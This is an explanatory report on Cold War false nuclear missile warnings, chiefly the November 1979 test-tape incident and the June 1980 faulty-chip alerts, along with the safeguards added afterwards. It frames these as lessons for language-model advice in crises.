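# Safeguards adopted after Cold War false missile warnings, and their use for language-model advice in crises

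## How the United States judged missile warnings before November 1979

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built a system of satellites, radars and computers to detect a nuclear missile attack before the warheads arrived. Both systems sometimes gave false warnings, and three cases became well known. On 9 November 1979 simulated attack data got into the live computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, and screens at several American headquarters showed a mass Soviet raid. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty chip at NORAD caused it to send other headquarters false reports of missiles. On 26 September 1983 Soviet warning satellites reported American missile launches that had not happened.

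What did the two governments change after the false warnings, and did the changes work? The answers matter partly because similar precautions might help officials who use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence or propose action in a crisis. Before November 1979, the United States already had two safeguards that a common account traces to the false warnings: a conference at which senior officers assess a threat, and the confirmation of a launch by a second, different kind of sensor.

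### Sensors, computers and command posts

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the June 1980 incidents, divided the American system into three parts. Sensors detected launches, computers and communication links analysed and distributed the data, and officers at command posts judged what the data meant and could alert forces.

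Infrared satellites were the first sensors to detect a launch, by the heat of the burning rocket motor. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described their coverage to President Jimmy Carter in the Department of Defense's *Questions Brought up at the Presidential Visit to the National Command Center* (1978). One satellite, with a ground station in Australia, covered the Soviet and Chinese missile fields. Two more, with a ground station in the United States, covered the waters from which submarines might fire.

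Ground radars came next. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), in service since 1960, tracked land-based missiles. New radars called PAVE PAWS were to track submarine-launched missiles off the east and west coasts. In 1978, Brown did not expect the Massachusetts radar to be ready until April 1979, or the California radar until a year later. Until then, the Pacific coast depended on older coastal radars. Two radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico, and a radar called PARCS detected land-based missiles near the end of their flight.

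There were four main command posts. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) was in the Pentagon, and its alternate site (ANMCC) was at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent data directly to all four posts. NORAD also analysed the data on submarine-launched missiles and sent its results to the other three posts, so a duty officer at SAC in Nebraska or at the Pentagon could compare two displays, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD. All other sensors, including BMEWS, sent data only to NORAD, and the other posts received only the results from NORAD's computers. Once PAVE PAWS was working, an officer at SAC could therefore check a warning of a submarine attack against both satellite and radar data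 without relying on NORAD. For an attack by land-based missiles, the officer still received satellite data directly but depended on NORAD for radar confirmation.

Much therefore depended on NORAD's computers. NORAD began to network the warning systems in 1972, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Air Force had started a programme in 1968 to replace the computers, but Hart and Goldwater wrote that the new system came on line only in 1979. Congress's auditors at GAO criticised the system in *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blaming bad management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the task. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other posts to show that the lines were open, using the same circuits that would carry word of a real attack.

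### How many minutes each missile left

If a Soviet submarine had fired a missile from waters near the American coast, satellites would have detected it shortly after launch and a coastal radar within minutes. The older coastal radars gave three to seven minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive.

A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites would have detected it first, 25 to 30 minutes before impact. The BMEWS radars would have detected it several minutes later, about 15 minutes before impact, and the PARCS radar would have detected it only as it descended.

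Leaders could not count on having all that time. In October 1977 Charles Duncan, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave Carter figures of 17 minutes for land-based missiles and a little over five for submarine-launched ones. A White House briefing paper the next month treated both as the time available for a decision, according to records that the National Security Archive (2024) published. Submarine-launched missiles could also destroy many of the ground radars and command posts, so Hart and Goldwater assumed that the whole system might work for only a short time after the first detection.

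### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a missile launch with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars detect echoes from solid objects. An event that causes a false warning from one sensor is therefore unlikely to cause one from the other at the same time. Some natural events in the atmosphere or on the ground give off infrared signals like those of a missile, but there is no missile for a radar to track. The Moon returned a radar echo to a BMEWS station in Greenland in October 1960, but it would not look like a burning motor to a satellite. Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that dual phenomenology had been a fundamental feature of the warning system's design "for many years".

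Officers could also check a warning against the order in which the sensors should react. On 21 June 1978 a computer error in the PARCS system set off an alarm. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote the same day in *Daily Report Item* (Odom 1978) that an attack had looked very unlikely from the beginning, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the sequence. Other sensors should have detected real missiles first.

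Defense Secretary Harold Brown's answers to President Carter in 1978 included a history of false alarms. NORAD generated alarms at three levels. A level-three alarm meant a number of threat reports that would rarely occur without an attack, and the Department of Defense calculated that each warning system would produce a false one less than once a year. False level-two alarms were to occur less than once in ten years. A level-one alarm was "almost certainly caused by a missile attack", and false ones were to occur less than once in 25 years.

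| Date | System | Cause | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | BMEWS | The Moon | 3 |
| 3 November 1964 | BMEWS | Computer software | 3 |
| 30 March 1966 | BMEWS | Several satellites | 3 |
| 18 March 1975 | BMEWS | Staff error | 1 |
| 28 August 1976 | Infrared satellites | Launch of an American Polaris missile | 3 |
| 13 December 1976 | Infrared satellites | Computer hardware | 1 |

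Brown gave the total as seven, though the list has six entries. NORAD's commander also rated confidence in each alarm on a scale from "no" to "high", and the rating was "no" every time.

Every alarm caused by a real object stayed at the lowest level. Both alarms at the highest level came from inside the system, one caused by a person and the other by a machine. Two cases are a small sample, but the events of November 1979 and June 1980 fit the same pattern. A second kind of sensor is a good defence against false alarms caused by real objects, such as the Moon. It helps with a computer fault only if officers can get the sensor data by a route that avoids the faulty computer.

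### The three conferences

When a display showed a possible launch, officers at the four command posts discussed it by telephone. The procedure had three stages.

The missile display conference was the first and by far the most common. Engineers had to keep the satellites sensitive enough to miss no launch, so the satellites also picked up a steady flow of harmless events that somebody had to judge. Duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, about twelve a day. These dealt either with such events or with changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. Officers held another 78 conferences in 1979, about one every five days, and 69 in the first half of 1980, about one every two or three days, on detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater gave no reason for the increase. These figures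 exclude errors by computers and communications equipment. NORAD guessed that such errors happened two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of them before June 1980.

A display conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference followed. This brought in people senior to the duty officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. It also started steps to help forces survive an attack. For example, crews might prepare an airborne command post for take-off so that leaders could still direct forces if they lost their headquarters on the ground.

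This second conference, the threat assessment conference, appears in a White House notification table dated 16 February 1977, nearly three years before the November 1979 incident. The table, released by Carter's presidential library, lists it as the call that followed when NORAD detected a possible missile attack. Only the duty officer of the White House Communications Agency joined from the President's staff, and the table marks the President's own participation "Not Applicable". If NORAD's assessment was medium or high, the call immediately became a missile attack conference, which could bring in the President. That escalation therefore depended on one command's confidence in its own data.

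The procedure was used in practice. The PARCS error of June 1978 led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference, which Odom noted was the third that year.

The missile attack conference was the last stage. Under the 1977 table, the national security adviser or a deputy joined the call, and the White House immediately activated OPAL, an emergency plan whose drills involved evacuation by helicopter. The President joined if the most senior participant requested this.

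By October 1980, nobody had convened a real missile attack conference, so drills are the only evidence of how one might have gone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise IVORY ITEM* (1977) describes the first of a series, held on 12 May 1977 to familiarise participants with the conference and with NORAD's part in assessing a threat. The drills had mixed results, and one later drill never started because the Secretary of Defense could not assemble all the commanders on a secure line. President Carter took part on 6 October 1977, in a simulated attack by land-based missiles. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, remembered that more than 20 people were on the call and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. The National Security Archive's records show that Brzezinski then ordered unnecessary participants to stay off the line.

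### Two conferences about real objects

Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. Two dealt with the false data of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two, in October 1979 and March 1980, began with real objects in the air or in space.

In the simpler case, in March, the Soviet Union fired missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Such launches were not unusual, but one missile's "fan", the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), SAC changed its readiness at 9.30 p.m. Washington time on 14 March. The conference began two minutes later, and the President's airborne command post began to roll. After five minutes the officers could tell that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka,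 on Soviet territory, and ended the call. Odom thought the conference might not have been necessary but was prudent. He reported two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater reported four and dated the event to 15 March.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the National Military Command Center (NMCC) telephoned Odom. One of three West Coast radars, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer at the Pentagon should, strictly, have moved on to a different call, code-named NUCFLASH, which covered unexplained launches and would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

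Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence with four or five minutes left. He told Brzezinski that the White House switchboard could have connected the President instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for the President to make any confident decision.

The duty officer reasoned sensibly from the timing and the lack of a matching detection by a second radar. This was not dual phenomenology, because a second radar relies on the same physics as the first. Odom's memorandum contains nothing about what the satellites showed.

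The cause is less settled than the Senate report suggests. Hart and Goldwater attributed the false warning to a rocket body in low orbit that was close to falling back to Earth. But two days after the event, Odom told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that a decaying Soviet space object looked less probable after further investigation, and that the radar's software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. The senators wrote a year later and may have had better information, but they did not explain what had resolved the earlier doubt.

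### Launch on warning

Odom sent his account of the October call as background to an argument about the nuclear war plan. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike on sensor evidence, before enemy warheads land. The alternative is to ride out the attack and respond afterwards with whatever forces and headquarters remain. The Joint Chiefs defined "launch under attack" in the same way as launch on warning, but some commanders used it only for a launch after they had confirmed the attack.

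The National Security Archive (2019) found that planners added a launch-under-attack option, limited to land-based Minuteman missiles, to the war plan on 1 October 1979, two days before the call about Mount Hebo. The President still decided whether to use it. Its supporters thought it would deter a Soviet first strike because an attacker could not be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos. That autumn, Odom urged Brzezinski to have the option withdrawn, partly because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack.

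In 1969 a White House analyst prepared arguments against firing missiles on warning of an attack. One was that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. Contractors at McDonnell Douglas later took the opposite view. They judged that a false alarm from any one system was a negligible risk, and that the chance of simultaneous, matching false alarms from two systems measuring different phenomena was "infinitesimal".

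That estimate is reasonable for errors that occur separately in each sensor, but it leaves out common-cause failure, in which one fault causes several supposedly independent checks to fail at once. At NORAD, the data from all the sensors ran through the same computer system.

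## The exercise data of November 1979 and the separation of testing from live warning

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers in Cheyenne Mountain with data that simulated a Soviet missile attack. Some of the data got into the live warning system, which automatically sent it to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain.

### What the officers saw

The Department of Defense issued a statement the same day. A British government note, published online by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, quotes the statement and gives 10.50 a.m. Eastern time as the time somebody loaded the test tape. *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, by the MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden, puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The two times are consistent if Forden was using Colorado time, which is two hours behind Washington.

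The display showed convincing signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, as Wright (2015) describes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The same warning was appearing at several command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch.

Neither the realistic pattern nor the agreement among command posts was good evidence of an attack. Test data of this kind is meant to resemble a real raid, and the command posts agreed because NORAD's computers had sent them all the same data. Officers could discover this common-cause failure only by checking information that had not passed through those computers.

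### The first eight minutes

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* adds two more timings, and together the sources give a rough sequence of events.

| Time after the warning appeared | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the Pentagon notice anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced | Brown's memorandum |
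| About 1 minute | Inconsistencies begin to emerge at NORAD too | Brown's memorandum |
| 3 minutes | Test data stops entering the live system | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| Under 6 minutes | Officers on the conference call judge the threat spurious | Brown's memorandum |
| 8 minutes | NORAD gives its assessment that no attack is under way | Air Force Historical Foundation |

NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the display was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. Fighters and the President's airborne command post took off. Meanwhile, the deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference.

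Sensor data showed that the warning was false. The infrared satellites and their communication links were working normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working normally and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. In Britain, where two military headquarters had raised their alert level, the radar station at Fylingdales detected no threat.

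Officers needed to know both that the sensors had detected nothing and that they were working, because a broken radar would also have detected nothing. Brown also credited the direct links from the sensors to SAC and the Pentagon, which let officers there find anomalies at least as fast as NORAD's own staff.

According to a National Security Archive headline, screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". The weight of the evidence is against that conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation also gives eight minutes but says NORAD concluded that no attack was underway, and Brown wrote that officers had settled the matter in less than six minutes. According to the British note, NORAD declared a false alarm within a minute of Britain's receiving the warning. When Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD that December, officers told him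 that almost from the start they had seen a very high probability that the warning was false.

The conference procedure is also evidence against the headline. A medium or high assessment from NORAD would have turned the call into a missile attack conference, and nobody convened one. NORAD's lowest rating was "no" confidence in an attack, and the contradiction may have arisen because a summary dropped the word "no", reversing the meaning.

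Brown considered a missile attack conference unnecessary because officers had recognised the anomalies early. As a result, Carter did not hear of the warning at the time. "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately", he wrote on Brown's memorandum, according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and wanted Brown to state explicitly what had happened.

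Brown concluded that the incident was reassuring overall because people had been able to override the computer's mistake. That is a fair description of the six minutes, but it is less convincing about the system, since Brown also conceded that there had been several errors in it and that NORAD's computers still had bugs.

### The story of the wrong tape

According to the Pentagon's statement, somebody loaded a test tape as part of a planned computer test. How its contents reached the live warning display is unexplained. Press reports based on Pentagon briefings wrongly blamed a member of NORAD's staff for loading an exercise tape by mistake, and many later accounts, including Forden's, repeat this.

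NORAD appointed an Operations Review Board, similar to the boards that investigate aircraft accidents, and the board spent four months investigating. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported the outcome to the Air Force's chief of staff on 14 March. The board had concentrated on a device called the Message Generator Recorder but could not reproduce the exact failure, even in a last test on 14 February. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

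NORAD did not know how the exercise data had entered the live warning system, so it could not be sure that correcting any one mistake would prevent a repeat. Better labels and training might have been enough if a careless operator had picked up the wrong tape, but NORAD needed a precaution that would work whatever the cause.

The State Department gave America's NATO allies a more accurate account in private on 28 November, telling them that the cause was the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape and not an operator's error. Ruling out operator error was premature, because the board had not yet finished its work.

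### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about 9 November comes from Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. His memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), which the National Security Archive quotes at length, retells an account by Brzezinski.

In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He decided to wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets, and told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. One minute before he intended to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning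 systems were not reporting any launches.

Somebody loaded the test tape at 10.50 a.m. Washington time, so the 3 a.m. call cannot have been about that warning. The National Security Archive nevertheless dated the call to 9 November when it published its records in 2012. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

June fits much better. A false warning reached SAC at 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that a threat assessment conference was held early that morning. Odom monitored that call and described it as "eerie". The June fault also replaced zeros with twos, which might produce a figure of 2,200, but not 250.

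Gates's account still points to November in one detail, since he gives the cause as exercise tapes. But he was writing many years later and at second hand, and may have confused the two events. The other night-time call of the period, about the radar at Mount Hebo on 3 October 1979, concerned a single missile and so fits the story poorly. Brzezinski's story is probably true in outline, but it is weak evidence for how close the November warning came to reaching the President.

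### Why NORAD tested on live computers

NORAD was using its 427M computer system for live warning while still writing and testing the system's software. The system should have been fully ready in 1976, but GAO found that the date had slipped to November 1981. By then it consisted of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions.

The choice of machines made this harder. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered NORAD to use the standard computers of the military's worldwide command system, which were not designed for real-time work such as processing incoming missile data. To make up for this, NORAD's programmers had to write more complicated software, which cost nearly $3 million a year, or almost a quarter of NORAD's software resources. The computers also had too little capacity, and by 1978 NORAD had postponed 49 missile warning requirements as a result.

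GAO attributed the false warning to faulty procedures, not to these problems. But the problems help explain why there was so much to test and so little spare equipment for testing.

NORAD officers told Hart in December 1979 that they had already recommended an additional computer for testing, isolated from the live system. Their superiors had refused it for lack of funds.

### A ban on surprise connections

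The first remedy was a rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence.

That was too confident. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how test data again entered the warning system as real data on two successive days in March 1980. Both times the data came from a sensor site, and a general was supervising the test.

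On 5 March, staff were testing the PAVE PAWS radar in California before it entered service. The first two simulations went well. In the third, the radar's computer classified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, where officers immediately recognised the error.

The test on 6 March involved a satellite ground station in Australia, and NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon took part. A switch at the station was in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. In a draft memorandum, the Joint Staff blamed the operator in Australia, but Under Secretary of Defense William Perry wrote that staff at Buckley, in Colorado, had given the Australian station the wrong order.

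The precautions did at least let everyone involved know at once what had happened. The organisers of the 6 March test had told all participants 72 hours ahead, warning lights at NORAD showed that a test was in progress, and an open telephone line connected everyone involved. Neither day's events went beyond a missile display conference, and no forces reacted.

In November, by contrast, officers at other posts had received test data without knowing about the test. Advance notice did not stop bad data from getting through in March, but it gave the people who received the data an obvious explanation. However, officers who expect test data might dismiss a real warning that arrives during the test.

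### The separate test facility

The lasting remedy was a test facility in Colorado Springs, outside Cheyenne Mountain, which was a larger version of the isolated computer that NORAD had asked for before. Its computers worked in the same way as the live system, and Hart and Goldwater described it as "electrically and physically separated" from the mountain. NORAD could use it to develop and test software and hardware changes, and to run stress tests, which overload a system to find out where it fails.

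The facility cost $16 million. It began initial operation on 29 September 1980 and was due to be fully operational in March 1981. NORAD leased the computers from Honeywell and bought some of the other equipment from Ford Aerospace. Officials approved the project and its purchases in less than two months, a process that normally took 12 to 18 months. The same need had existed earlier but had not been considered urgent enough to fund.

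The facility was meant to do more than prevent false warnings. In a March 1980 letter, Hartinger presented it as a way to finish the 427M system without disturbing live operations. Forden writes that the Pentagon built it to train operators, but GAO describes it as a place for developing and testing software.

Separating the test computers from the live ones suited a failure that nobody could explain, because without a connection neither a mistaken operator nor a faulty machine can send data from one to the other. A ban on connections, by contrast, depends on people remembering and obeying it.

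GAO concluded in May 1981 that this type of false alert should not recur. It based that judgement on the facility's design, since the facility had been running for less than eight months. The judgement is sound, but it covers only tests that NORAD moves to the facility. New radars, satellite stations and the links between command posts still need testing elsewhere, and the mishaps of March 1980 arose in such tests. Separation also cannot prevent a fault in the live equipment.

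After the false warning on 3 June 1980, engineers had no separate system for testing, so they tried to find the fault by running the live system in the same configuration. On 6 June they reproduced the fault and sent SAC a second false warning.

### Hawaii, January 2018

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency mistakenly sent people in the state a phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The agency had no missile sensors. In a real attack, the American military's Pacific Command would have called the agency, whose task was then to warn the public.

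The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, published its investigation in April 2018. It found that the emergency management agency's night supervisor had decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff, so was not supervising the people who received it.

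Shortly after 8 a.m. the night supervisor telephoned the day shift, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recorded message. The message began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also included the words "This is not a drill", contrary to the agency's standard script.

One warning officer later reported hearing those words but not the word "exercise", and believed the attack was real. Colleagues in the room understood it was a drill. The officer selected the live missile alert from a menu that also offered the test version, and clicked "yes" at the prompt to confirm sending it. The prompt was the same for tests and real alerts, and the agency did not require a second person to approve the message.

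Officials confirmed with Pacific Command within minutes that there was no missile, but the correction did not reach people's phones until 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had no message ready for a false alarm and no plan for issuing one.

Afterwards the agency required that supervisors get advance notice of every drill and that two officers approve every test and alert. It also prepared a standard correction message. The FCC recommended that emergency agencies separate their testing software from their live software. In July 2018 it adopted a rule requiring broadcasters and others who transmit emergency alerts to report a false alert to the FCC within 24 hours of discovering it.

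Separate software protects well against slips, such as an officer who means to run a test and picks the wrong line on a menu. It would probably not have stopped the Hawaii alert, because an officer who believes that a missile is coming will open the live system on purpose. Requiring a second officer protects better against that mistake, since others in the room knew that the call was a drill. NORAD's officers in 1979 could check their display against satellites and radars, but the officer in Hawaii had only the telephone call, which was itself part of the drill.

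## The faulty chip of June 1980 and the checks added to warning messages

Early on 3 June 1980, seven months after test data had got into NORAD's live system, screens at SAC and later at the Pentagon again showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States. This time the cause was a faulty 46-cent chip, which had begun to put wrong numbers into the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. NORAD's own staff could not see those messages.

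### How twos replaced zeros

The filler messages that NORAD sent to check its lines had the same format as a real attack warning. They included spaces for the numbers of submarine-launched and land-based missiles, which held zeros when there was no attack. This made each line check a realistic test, but it also meant that changing a few digits could turn the message into a report of a nuclear attack.

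Hart and Goldwater and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Brown sent to President Carter on 7 June, explain how the fault worked:

1. The sensors sent their data to NORAD's main computers, which correctly found no missiles.
2. The results then took two routes. One led to NORAD's own screens, which stayed correct throughout.
3. The other led to a communications multiplexer, a small computer that turned the results into messages for the other command posts.
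4. A faulty chip in the multiplexer changed some zeros to twos, so that 000 might become 002, 200 or 220. The fault was random both in the digits it changed and in the command posts that received them.
5. Computers at the other posts displayed the numbers automatically.

NORAD's staff assumed that the other posts saw the same data they did. When SAC telephoned about an attack, the staff could check their own screens and the sensors, but not the message that had caused the alarm.

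In August, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) listed three causes: the failed circuit, programs that were poor at detecting errors, and the lack of any way for NORAD's staff to inspect what they were sending. Correcting any one of them before 3 June would have prevented the false alerts or ended them sooner. These three causes explain the alerts better than the chip alone, because electronic parts fail and a warning system has to handle such failures.

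### The morning of 3 June

At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Less than two minutes after the first warning, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, as standing instructions required.

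The display then cleared, but six minutes after the first warning it showed 2,020 land-based missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. Six minutes later, 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screen. The duty officer there opened a missile display conference, and the screen soon showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed, though nothing had exploded.

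Hart and Goldwater identified three clues that convinced officers the data was false:

- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing very different attacks.

The best evidence of a false alarm was that the sensors had detected no missiles. Officers could see readings directly from the sensors on the same boards that displayed the computer's output. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, NORAD's data also showed throughout that all the sensors were working properly.

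The other two clues depended on luck, because the fault happened to produce random numbers and send different ones to different posts. If it had sent the same believable numbers to everyone, as happened with the exercise data in November 1979, officers would have had only the sensors as evidence that their screens were wrong.

Officers recognised the error within two or three minutes, according to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memorandum with suggested answers to questions about the incidents. Yet according to a NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the Pentagon's duty officer opened the display conference 14 minutes after the first warning and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later. That conference ended 32 minutes after the first warning.

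The duty officer brought in more senior people even though everyone already thought the warning was false. Hart and Goldwater wrote that this was a way to end the incident and make sure that all parties knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction published on russianforces.org, calls this explanation "way too generous" and finds no good reason for the decision. NORAD had already said several times that it saw no attack.

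The criticism is fair. The conference was a poor way to spread an all-clear, because it caused an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. The reconstruction suggests that officers needed a checklist option for a display they did not trust and could not explain.

### The same fault on 28 May and 6 June

The chip had already caused a false warning on 28 May, which lasted about six seconds. Nobody took any action to protect forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation, which had not found the fault by 3 June.

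The table shows the false counts at the three command posts that received them. NORAD's own screens never showed any.

| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate site in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | None | 9,000 |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

After the 3 June incident, Carter asked whether the two computer systems involved were connected and what had triggered the warning. Brzezinski (1980) replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that they were, but that the connection had apparently not caused both to behave in the same way. Nobody yet knew the cause, but it later turned out that both sets of false numbers had come from one device at NORAD.

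NORAD and the other posts immediately took two precautions. They kept a secure telephone line open between them, under a special watch condition called "Voice Tell", so that officers could overrule a false display by speaking to each other. NORAD also installed what Budura called a "software trap", meant to detect the error if it happened again and interrupt the message.

NORAD then put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June, hoping that the error would recur and reveal its source. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The trap, a program written to catch the earlier error, did not detect it at first, and false numbers reached SAC, the Pentagon and the alternate site. The Department of Defense did not explain why, but the chip changed digits at random, so the program might well have missed a new combination.

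SAC's crews started their engines again, because their instructions had not changed. But officers dealt with the warning much faster than on 3 June. The Pentagon opened a missile display conference after two minutes, NORAD reported no confidence in the warning, and the conference ended two minutes later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false number appeared. The open telephone line may have helped, but so would everyone's memory of the same thing happening three days before.

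GAO, writing eleven months after the event, lists 6 June among the threat assessment conferences, almost certainly by mistake. Odom told Brzezinski in a White House memorandum on 6 June that officers had kept the warning below that level. Brown's memorandum of 7 June and NORAD's chronology both describe only a missile display conference.

### Did the engineers find the cause?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD "reproduced" the mistake on 6 June. The Pentagon gave a similar account at the time, saying that the computer had deliberately been left on to help find out what had gone wrong, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*.

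On 12 July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD had tested the suspect circuit and could not make it fail again. Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive notes that this conflicts with the Senate report, but suggests that only later attempts to reproduce the fault may have been unsuccessful.

That is probably right. The error came back on 6 June while the whole system was running in its earlier configuration, and by July engineers were testing a suspected part. A part that fails only now and then may work perfectly on a test bench. The error may also have been going to return on 6 June whatever NORAD did, in which case the engineers had just kept the machine running and waited.

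The evidence that the fault lay in the multiplexer is strong. All three incidents involved the same configuration of NORAD's computers, and the false numbers appeared only in data that had passed through that device. Ford Aerospace, a contractor on the system, worked with NORAD's engineers and concluded that a 74175 chip had caused the June events.

The reason the chip failed is much less clear. Its pins were tarnished, but four separate analyses found that the tarnish had not contributed. The physical cause was still unknown in August. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, quotes a Pentagon document's explanation that the chip "simply wore out", but the investigators had not established this.

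Putting twos in place of zeros cannot produce two of the false counts, 6 and 9,000. The 74175 stores four binary digits, or bits. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. Two wrong bits can turn it into a 6 (0110) or a 9 (1001). The same fault could therefore have produced these two counts, but this is only a guess.

Because of the uncertainty, NORAD needed checks that would catch a wrong message whichever part had corrupted it. Its system contained 552 circuit boards broadly similar to the one that failed, all built to commercial rather than military standards. Replacing one chip would have left the other boards as they were, and NORAD could not redesign and replace them quickly.

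### New checks on the messages

NORAD and SAC made six main changes to prevent another false warning of this kind.

| Change | Failure it addressed |
|---|---|
| Programs that traced each message through every stage of its preparation | A message could leave NORAD with different contents from those the main computer had supplied |
| Cyclic redundancy checks | Simpler checks missed groups of errors |
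| A display of outgoing messages at NORAD, with alarms | NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending |
| A new format for line checks | A few wrong digits could turn a routine test into an attack warning |
| Release of every warning by NORAD's commander | Equipment could send a warning that no person had approved |
| Comparison of NORAD's data with direct sensor data at SAC | SAC raised its readiness on NORAD's display alone |

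NORAD's messages had carried error checks before June 1980, but the computers removed and restored them as each message moved through the system. This was a serious weakness, because an error that arose after one check was removed and before the next was added would look like part of the original message.

By August, NORAD was running the simple checks continuously in its own system and in the computers at the receiving posts. The Department of Defense told Carter that this was not enough. If the same fault had occurred then, false messages would very probably have appeared on the screens again, because simple checks catch isolated random errors well but can miss a burst of them.

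A cyclic redundancy check misses far fewer errors. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a number agreed in advance, and sends the remainder with the message. The receiver does the same division and rejects the message if the remainders differ.

As an example in ordinary numbers, suppose a missile count is 000 and a simple check records only whether its digits add up to an odd or even number. Their sum is 0, which is even. If a fault changes the count to 200 or 220, the sum becomes 2 or 4, which is also even, so the false count passes. Suppose instead that the check records the remainder after division by 7. The remainder is 0 for 000, but 4 for 200 and 3 for 220, so the receiver rejects both false counts. Replacing any of the zeros in 000 with twos always leaves a remainder other than 0.

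Real systems do this in binary, with a special form of division and a much larger divisor. A well-designed check that adds 16 bits to a message catches every burst of errors up to 16 bits long and misses only about one in 65,000 of most longer bursts. The sender must calculate the check before the message reaches the faulty part. A check calculated after the multiplexer had changed the zeros would have matched the wrong numbers.

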